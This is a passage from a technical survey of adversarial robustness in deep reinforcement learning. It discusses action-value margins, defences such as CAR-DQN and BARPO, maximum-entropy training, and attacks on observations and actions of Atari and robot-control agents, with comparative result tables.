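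Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, so performance and robustness do not conflict in principle. The policy chooses the right action for the true state whatever the attacker shows, so it earns as much as it would without an attack, and no attacked policy can earn more than that. The three-state example violates the assumption completely, since the attacker can show states with a different optimal action.

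The assumption can fail only in states within the budget of a tie or of a sudden jump in the true action values. Where those values change continuously with the state, the best action can switch between two states only if there is a tie somewhere between them. The reasoning behind the CLEVER-Q theorem gives a similar result. If each lead in the true values has a sensitivity of at most L, the assumption can fail only in states where the true value gap is Lε or less.

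The 2024 paper claims that such states are extremely rare in complex tasks, with a volume of around εᵈ when the state consists of d numbers. That would be right if actions tied only at isolated points. But two actions whose values cross usually tie along a whole boundary, and the region within ε of a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. With ε at 0.01 and four inputs, that region is roughly one part in a hundred of the state space, rather than one in a hundred million. Even if the volume is small, an agent may pass through such a state in every episode.

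The claim that ties are rare may also fail in games with duplicate actions. Pong's two upward moves, for example, presumably have equal true values in nearly every state. These ties are harmless because a perturbation doesn't change the set of best actions, but the theorem about exceptional states is of little use until someone merges the duplicates.

A simpler argument doesn't depend on how rarely the attack changes the action. Suppose the attacker shows an observation on the other side of a boundary, and the optimal policy takes the action that is best there. If the leads have a sensitivity of at most L, that action is at most Lε worse than the best one in the true state. The total loss is then at most Lε/(1 − γ), even if this happens at every step. The argument fails where the true values jump, as at the edge of a cliff, because L is then infinite. It is also hard to apply to images, because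 the game doesn't determine which action is best for an altered frame that it could never show.

### Small average errors and large local ones

Even if the optimal policy is robust, a DQN that plays Pong perfectly loses every point when the brightness changes by one step. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to how training measures error.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.01. A network's values are exactly right except in 100 narrow spikes, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.00001 wide, where the wrong action has the highest value. The spikes cover only 0.1% of the states, so the agent plays almost perfectly without an attack. But the attacker can reach a spike from every state. If the error inside each spike is 1, the largest error is 1 but the average error is only 0.001.

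They prove that this can happen under any measure that averages the errors, even one that gives large errors extra weight. Limiting the largest error (the infinity norm) rules it out. By Farahmand's argument about the action gap, errors of at most e can make the network pick the wrong action only where the true gap is 2e or less, so the attacker can succeed only where the top actions are nearly tied in value.

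The true values are unknown during training, so researchers measure the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between a Q-value and its Q-learning target. If the largest Bellman error is b, the largest error in the values is at most b/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.001 still allows value errors of up to 0.1, so the best action is guaranteed to rank first only where its true value exceeds that of every other action by more than 0.2.

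Their method, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest Bellman error. For each recorded step, in which the agent took action a in state s, earned reward r and reached state s′, the loss is

the largest value, over all perturbed observations ŝ within the budget, of |r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(ŝ, a)|

The method also gives more weight to the steps in a batch with the largest losses. It pulls the Q-values at all nearby observations towards the same target, which reduces sensitivity. Unlike SA-DQN and RADIAL, it doesn't require a particular margin, so the rewards determine its size.

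The 2024 paper compares CAR-DQN with agents trained on averaged errors. The attacks use a 10-step search at 1/255:

| Training error | Road Runner, no attack | Road Runner, attacked | Bank Heist, no attack | Bank Heist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 43,795 | 0 | 1,325.5 | 27.0 |
| Average with extra weight on large errors | 30,620 | 0 | 1,314.5 | 18.5 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,500 | 48,230 | 1,356.0 | 1,356.5 |
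| CAR-DQN, all steps weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,760 | 1,326.0 | 1,316.0 |

In the last row, the method weights the recorded steps equally but still looks for the worst observation around each one, and it keeps most of its robustness. The first two agents apparently trained without that local search. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling errors near the states the agent visits, and less from concentrating on the worst steps in a batch.

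In the same experiments, when CAR-DQN trained only on the single worst step in each batch, its Road Runner agent had a certification rate of only 0.7%. Its reward was still stable under the search attack, at 24,540 compared with 25,160 without an attack.

### The 2025 extension

In 2025, Li and colleagues restated the consistency assumption as a limit on the attacker, who may show the agent only observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. This leaves out the same exceptional states as before. They also extended the theory from Q-values to action probabilities, where the margin appears directly.

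Suppose a trained policy is close to a reference policy that always ranks the optimal action first. Closeness here means that the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most δ in every state after multiplying by μ(s), the weight of that state. The theorem then treats a state as potentially vulnerable if the reference policy gives two actions probabilities that differ by no more than

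2 × √(2δ/μ(s))

When δ is 0.005, this threshold is 0.2 for a weight of 1 and 0.63 for a weight of 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest in rarely visited states, and an attack tends to push the agent into those states.

The condition as written covers near-ties between any two actions, including two that the policy almost never takes. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would count as a near-tie, although the probability margin is 0.97. Only a near-tie involving the top action can change the greedy choice, so the probability margin would be a more precise test.

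The extension also has some of the most complete published results on these Atari games. It compares four defences trained with bounds at 1/255 under two attacks, the 10-step search and MinBest, which also tries to lower the probability of the agent's best action. This table shows the lower of the two scores:

| Game | Agent | Certified, 1/255 | No attack | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
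| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 99.1% | 1,236.0 | 1,232.2 | 1,029.8 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL | 98.2% | 1,341.8 | 1,341.8 | 732.6 |
| Bank Heist | WocaR | 98.7% | 1,315.0 | 1,312.0 | 1,041.4 |
| Bank Heist | CAR-DQN | 97.4% | 1,349.6 | 1,347.4 | 1,191.0 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 81.9% | 46,372 | 44,960 | 3,074 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL | 99.4% | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 |
| Road Runner | WocaR | 95.6% | 43,686 | 45,636 | 6,538 |
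| Road Runner | CAR-DQN | 76.0% | 49,398 | 47,526 | 15,592 |

In both games, CAR-DQN has the lowest certification rate and the highest score under attack at 1/255. At 5/255, it leads on Bank Heist but falls well behind RADIAL on Road Runner.

How robust an agent appears can depend on the attack. On Pong at 5/255, RADIAL scored 21.0 under the search attack and 4.9 under MinBest, while CAR-DQN scored 21.0 under both. SA-DQN did worse under the search attack, so neither attack was always stronger. Both try to make the agent switch from its preferred action, so an attacker trained to minimize reward might lower all these scores further.

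### Why robust training still costs reward

Training against the strongest attacker often fails to find a policy that also plays well without an attack, although it should if the best policy and the best robust policy are the same. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that this training reduced the reward without an attack by between 32% and 72% on four simulated robots.

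They attribute the low reward to how training searches for a policy. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps, so it may stop far from the best policy. An attacker sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy along the way. Training can't get past these low-scoring policies, so it gets stuck at ones that are stable but earn little. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy of this kind.

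Their remedy, BARPO, trains against a different attacker, one that changes the action probabilities as much as possible instead of reducing the reward as much as possible. It also mixes in ordinary training. The table shows average rewards for two of the robots, with the lowest result from six attacks:

| Robot | Training | No attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary PPO | 5,048 | −213 |
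| HalfCheetah | Against the strongest attacker | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| HalfCheetah | BARPO | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | Ordinary PPO | 5,381 | −3,107 |
| Ant | Against the strongest attacker | 1,709 | 1,648 |
| Ant | BARPO | 5,024 | 2,825 |

On Ant, the policy trained against the strongest attacker lost 3% of its reward under attack, while BARPO lost 44%. By that measure the first policy is far more robust, but BARPO earned more both with and without an attack. A policy's relative loss can be small because its reward was low to begin with. BARPO's losses also show that reward and robustness still conflict in practice, even if the theory allows a policy to have both.

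### Making successful attacks less costly

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object to the aim of keeping actions fixed. They argue that there are too many possible observations for any training method to stabilize the policy's actions at all of them, and that a successful attack on a stabilized policy does as much damage as one on a policy that wasn't stabilized. They try to limit that damage instead.

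Their adversarial counterfactual error is the expected reward without an attacker minus the expected reward with one. Since the agent can't know the true state, it forms a belief, a set of probabilities over the states that could lie behind its observation. In the practical version, each step adds

reward expected if the observation is true − average reward over the states it might be hiding

and training lowers the discounted sum of these differences while raising the ordinary reward. For the car with the faulty GPS, driving fast may pay well at the reported position but badly if the car is really next to the wall. Slowing down earns about the same in both cases and so has a smaller error.

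Their theory has the same weakness as the bound by Zhang and colleagues. The sum can differ from the true loss by up to γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ limits how much the attack changes the probabilities of what comes next. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, K can be 100, so this term can reach 9,900 × Ξ, which exceeds the largest possible loss unless Ξ is below about 1%.

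The test results are stronger than the theory. In a motorway-driving simulation, RADIAL's score fell from 28.55 without an attack to 2.42 under an attack designed to change the action probabilities as much as possible. Ordinary PPO fell from 24.8 to 13.63, while A3B, the better of the two new methods, fell from 23.8 to 23.21. Against an attacker trained to reduce reward on HalfCheetah, A3B scored 4,478, compared with 3,441 for RADIAL and −388 for PPO. On Pong and Freeway, A3B matched or beat RADIAL under both attacks, though the attack budgets of 0.1 and 0.15 aren't comparable with the one-step and five-step budgets of the other Atari tests.

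Belaire and colleagues report rewards but not how often the attacks changed an action. The scores could therefore mean either that A3B's actions changed less often or that each change reduced the reward less. A3B also bases its beliefs on the assumption that attackers prefer large changes in the action probabilities. An attacker who makes small changes at moments when they greatly reduce the reward would not fit that assumption.

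## Random and continuous policies, where a small gap can go with robustness

Maximum-entropy training rewards an agent for acting randomly. In each state, it adds the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, multiplied by an entropy coefficient α, to the reward. For given action values, the best policy is then a softmax with temperature α, so a larger α brings the probabilities closer together and narrows the probability margin. Yet researchers often credit this kind of training with making agents robust, which seems to conflict with the idea that wide margins protect a policy.

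### Changed rewards and dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, tested agents in environments that differed from their training environments. In one task, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal. Ordinary training taught it a single route, while maximum-entropy training produced a random policy that used many. When the researchers added an obstacle, the ordinary policy almost always hit it, but the random policy often got around it.

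In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded when the displacement was small. At 1.5 to 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In the puck task, when the researchers knocked the puck aside mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient could handle large displacements.

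They also prove a lower bound on what such a policy earns when an adversary changes the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state. The agent has to train on a pessimistic version of the reward, equal to ln(r)/T plus the entropy of the next state, where r is the original reward and T the number of steps. The logarithm penalizes very low rewards heavily. The bound is then

worst-case total ≥ T × exp(J)

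where J is the expected sum of the pessimistic rewards and the policy's entropy over the episode, and the worst-case total also includes the entropy bonus. The adversary has a budget, which it can spend on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With a finite list of actions, that budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. A policy with an entropy of 0.5 per step therefore has a budget of at least 50 over 100 steps, and a more random policy has a guarantee against a larger set of changes.

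As stated, though, the bound can't be exactly right. In a one-step task where two actions both earn 1 and lead to the same state, a policy that picks each with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69. Its reward plus entropy bonus is therefore 1.69 even if the adversary does nothing, but the formula guarantees 2. The error comes from where the entropy bonus is set to zero. If the bonus is measured relative to a uniformly random policy, it is 0 here, and the formula guarantees 1, which is what the policy earns.

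Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, make this change of zero point in their analysis of changed rewards. They show that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who alters the rewards. If the adversary lowers the reward of action a by d(a), its choices must satisfy

average of exp(d(a)/α) over all actions ≤ 1

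so it can lower some rewards only by raising others.

Suppose two actions earn 2 and 1, and α is 1. The best maximum-entropy policy picks them with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary's most harmful allowed change lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, which makes both 1.62. The policy therefore earns at least 1.62 on average under any allowed change. An agent that always picked the first action would have a worse guarantee, because the adversary could lower its reward almost to 1.31 by raising the reward for the other action, which the agent never takes.

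With plain entropy, the most harmful change in this example would raise both rewards to 2.31. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that a policy would then be "robust" only to increases in reward, which is of little use.

A larger bonus protects against more changes but guarantees less reward. With α at 10, the policy picks the two actions with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and its guaranteed reward falls from 1.62 to 1.51. This lower guarantee holds against much larger changes, which could cut the reward of an agent that always picks the first action almost to −4.93.

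Randomizing actions doesn't help against every adversary. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's actions are, from state entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its time across many states. Policy entropy protects against an adversary with only local information, and state entropy protects against one with global information. Adding a bonus for policy entropy weakens the robustness bound against the global adversary.

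These results are consistent with the theorem that divides the gap by its sensitivity to the observation, because the adversaries here change an action's reward or the state it leads to, while the agent still observes the true state. An agent that knows many routes to the goal can still misjudge where the puck is under an observation attack.

Raising the temperature also leaves every input margin unchanged if the action values stay the same, as the earlier temperature table showed. Maximum-entropy training can therefore make the greedy action harder or easier to change only by altering the learned action values, including their sensitivity to the input.

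### Entropy and noisy observations

There is some evidence that it does alter the sensitivity. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system (three equations derived from a model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes instabilities in flames and fluid films). For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five entropy coefficients, including zero. The entropy bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the agents finished with the same objective.

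The researchers trained the agents on clean observations, then added Gaussian noise at three intensities and measured the percentage increase in control cost. On the Lorenz system, the increase was generally smaller for agents trained with more entropy. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, robustness improved up to an intermediate entropy coefficient and then worsened, especially at the largest one. More randomness in training therefore doesn't always make agents more robust, even to noise.

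They also looked for properties of the trained networks that could predict these results:

- **Product of layer norms.** This is the same kind of loose upper limit on sensitivity that Pedley and colleagues used for pruned networks. It fell as the entropy coefficient rose on Lorenz. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it fell and then rose again, as the losses under noise did.
- **Fisher information.** This measures how sharply the action distribution responds to small changes in the network's weights. Its values tended to be larger in the less robust agents.

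The layer norms suggest why policies with narrow margins can still be robust. Entropy in early training may have led to networks that react less to their input, in which case the robustness comes from this lower sensitivity and not from the narrow margins. The evidence is limited to similar trends across five coefficients.

The Fisher information is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the policy's randomness. These agents drew their actions from a Gaussian distribution, with a mean computed by the network and a standard deviation that was the same in every state. Doubling the standard deviation cuts the Fisher information to a quarter, even if the mean responds to the observation as before. The fixed standard deviation also gives every state the same entropy, so entropy can't show which states are most fragile for an agent. Because the perturbations were random noise, the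 experiment doesn't show how the agents would fare against perturbations chosen by an adversary.

Soft actor-critic is a widely used maximum-entropy method for continuous actions. Its standard version automatically adjusts the entropy bonus, which in practice holds entropy near a preset minimum. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023) changes the adjustment to let entropy rise above that minimum, and reports robustness to "adversarial attacks". In these attacks, a program replaced the agent's action with a small random one at random moments, on 5% of steps for a hopping robot and 20% for two other robots. The attacks did not alter the observations or search for harmful changes.

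Across 24 training runs per task, agents with higher entropy generally kept more of their reward when the program replaced their actions, though some earned less without interference. This is evidence that more random training helps agents recover from bad moves, but not that their actions are harder to change by altering their observations.

Kobayashi's tests on a real robot arm also give a reason not to treat low entropy as a sign of safety. The arm had to follow a moving target, sometimes while holding a weight or while a person pushed it around. These are the average results for standard soft actor-critic:

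| Situation | Reward | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 44.2 | −5.6 |
| Holding a weight | 12.3 | −7.3 |
| Moved by a person | 6.6 | −7.4 |

The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and a lower value means less randomness. The policy became less random in the two unfamiliar situations, where it also performed far worse. The agents with the changed bonus performed better in both, but their entropy also fell.

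In familiar situations, low entropy may instead indicate that the choice of action matters a lot. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine found that a maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically near areas with large penalties and more randomly once it had passed them. Relative action preference follows a similar pattern, since it is large where a wrong move would greatly reduce reward.

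### Sampling from a near-tie

A near-tie matters less if the agent samples its actions. If a perturbation changes two action probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), a greedy agent switches from the first action to the second, while a sampling agent behaves almost as before.

This stability can greatly reduce the agent's return even without an attack. If the two actions are worth 5 and 1, an attack lowers the greedy agent's expected return from 5 to 1 and the sampling agent's from 3.04 to 2.96. The sampling agent loses so little because it was already choosing the worse action nearly half the time. If the actions are worth about the same, sampling reduces the return only slightly, but the greedy agent also loses little when an attack changes its action.

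At a fixed temperature, a wide logit margin protects a sampling agent too, so the near-tie itself is not what keeps the agent stable. With two actions, a given change in the logits moves the probabilities most when they are close to equal. A perturbation that lowers the logit margin from 0 to −1 reduces the first action's probability by 0.23, but one that lowers the margin from 5 to 4 reduces it by only 0.01.

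A high temperature protects a policy that samples its actions, as the earlier example with two swapped Q-values showed. It can therefore produce both narrow margins and stable behaviour. Researchers testing an agent trained with an entropy bonus need to report whether it sampled its actions or took the most probable one, since the same network can look stable in one test and fragile in the other.

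### Continuous actions have no runner-up

A car's steering angle can take any value in a range. If the best angle is 10 degrees, then 10.001 degrees is almost as good, and 10.0001 is closer still. There is no second-best action, so the gap between the best action and the rest is always 0. The input margin also loses its meaning, because almost any perturbation changes the angle a little.

It makes more sense to ask how far the action moves. If the network's output changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, a perturbation of size ε can move it by at most Lε. So if the car can tolerate a steering error of t degrees, no perturbation smaller than t/L can cause a larger error. This has the same form as the theorem for discrete actions, with the tolerance in place of the gap. But the tolerance depends on the road and the speed, so it can't be read from the network's scores.

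For a policy that samples from a Gaussian distribution, researchers often measure the change in the whole distribution. If the standard deviation σ stays the same and the mean moves by m, the KL divergence is

m²/(2σ²)

A shift of 0.1 in the mean gives a divergence of 0.5 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.02 when σ is 0.5. A more random policy therefore looks more stable by this measure even when its mean moves just as far. The divergence fairly describes the policy's sampled behaviour, but not how the agent would behave if it always took the mean action. Measuring the shift of the mean avoids this problem but ignores changes in randomness.

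### Actions at their limits

Most robots have limits on the commands they can carry out, and the distance from a network's output to those limits can act much like a margin. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and a controller clips anything outside that range. If the network's output is 3, the motor receives 1, and a perturbation has to lower the output by more than 2 before the command changes.

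Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that policies which often used extreme actions were harder to attack. Their attacker, also a reinforcement-learning agent, perturbed each of the victim's actions, but not its observations, to try to steer it to a different goal. The attacker did better when it saw only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal than when it also saw the victim's observations.

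On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the attacker succeeded against some policies but had little success against others. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained 15 policies in addition to the original five and counted how often each one output exactly −1 or 1. The more often a policy did so, the less reward its attacker earned. Clipping may partly explain this. If the car clips its commands to the range from −1 to 1, adding 0.3 to a command of 1 has no effect, so the attacker can change that command only by lowering it.

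In Kobayashi's results, by contrast, the agents that coped better with replaced actions had higher entropy and used smaller actions on average. The difference between the attacks may explain this. Kobayashi's program replaced actions with values between −0.2 and 0.2, which changes a command of 0.1 little but a command of 1 a lot. So whether extreme actions help depends on the type of attack.

Jumping between extreme actions may even be a weakness when the attacker changes observations. Lee and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work in which policies that responded smoothly to observations resisted such attacks better. A controller that jumps between full forward and full reverse is stable far from the switching point, but near that point a tiny perturbation can reverse the motor. Constant switching also wears out physical parts.

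Policies can also be trained against the attacker instead of relying on extreme actions. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned vulnerable policies this way, the attacker reached its goal about 6 times per episode instead of 11. But without an attack, the fine-tuned policies reached their own goal 9.4 times instead of 11.5. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) has since proposed a general method for training agents whose actions an adversary can perturb.

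### Testing the substitutes

Attacks on observations can test whether a change in the action distribution is a good substitute for the margin. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* that many existing attacks follow the wrong signal. These attacks sample one action for the clean observation and one for the perturbed observation, then try to push the two apart, but much of the difference between the samples is due to chance. If the mean has moved by 0.05 and σ is 0.5, the sampled difference has the right sign only about 53% of the time, so the attack often steps in the wrong direction. Such attacks would make very random policies look more robust than they are.

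Their attack, DAPGD, instead maximizes the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. They tested it on three driving tasks with a simulated racing car, using a budget of 0.1 per input. The table shows the average reward under 100-step attacks. PGD is the sampled-action attack, and TPGD is an older attack based on the KL divergence.

| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
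|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| PGD | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| TPGD | 20.7 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| DAPGD | 20.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |

On Circle, the sampled-action attack barely lowered the reward, while the other two attacks each cut it by about a fifth. Comparing distributions therefore seems to matter more than which distance is used. Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best rival attack, but most of that average comes from Button, where it led by 45%. It led by 5% to 7% on the other two tasks.

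They also found that the Bhattacharyya distance worked better than the KL divergence in the same attack. That can't be true of every policy. If the policy is Gaussian and the observation affects only its mean, the KL divergence is exactly four times the Bhattacharyya distance. Their gradients then have the same signs, and DAPGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would take the same steps with either.

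These results show that changing the whole distribution is an effective way to lower reward. They don't show that the states where the distribution changes most are the ones where the agent loses most. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, come closer to that question by comparing attacks with different aims. They attacked agents that learn a world model, an internal simulation of the environment, and use it to practise. The agents controlled simulated robots from camera images. For each of four agents on 20 tasks, the researchers recorded which of five attacks did the most damage:

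| What the attack tries to do | Cases where it did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Lower the predicted value of the state | 32 of 80 |
| Raise the policy's entropy | 28 of 80 |
| Change the action distribution (KL divergence) | 12 of 80 |
| Change the agent's internal state | 4 of 80 |
| Make the observation conflict with the world model's prediction | 4 of 80 |

The attack that changed the action distribution as much as possible was usually not the most harmful one. As with discrete actions, a large change does little harm if the new actions work about as well as the old ones. However, counting how often each attack was the most harmful exaggerates the differences between them. On one of the two sets of tasks, R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent overall, averaged 0.350 out of a maximum of 1 under the attack on value and 0.351 under the attack on the action distribution. It averaged 0.819 under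 random noise.

The success of the entropy attack is consistent with the benefits of maximum-entropy training. During training, the agent can learn to recover from its random actions and to act precisely where it has to. An attacker who raises the entropy after training can add randomness in the states where the agent had learned to avoid it.

The agents in this benchmark also have memory, which none of the substitutes accounts for when computed for a single step. Perturbing only the first half of an episode generally did more damage than perturbing only the second half, probably because early errors stayed in the agents' internal state after the attack stopped. A perturbation can therefore leave the current action almost unchanged and still cause worse actions later.
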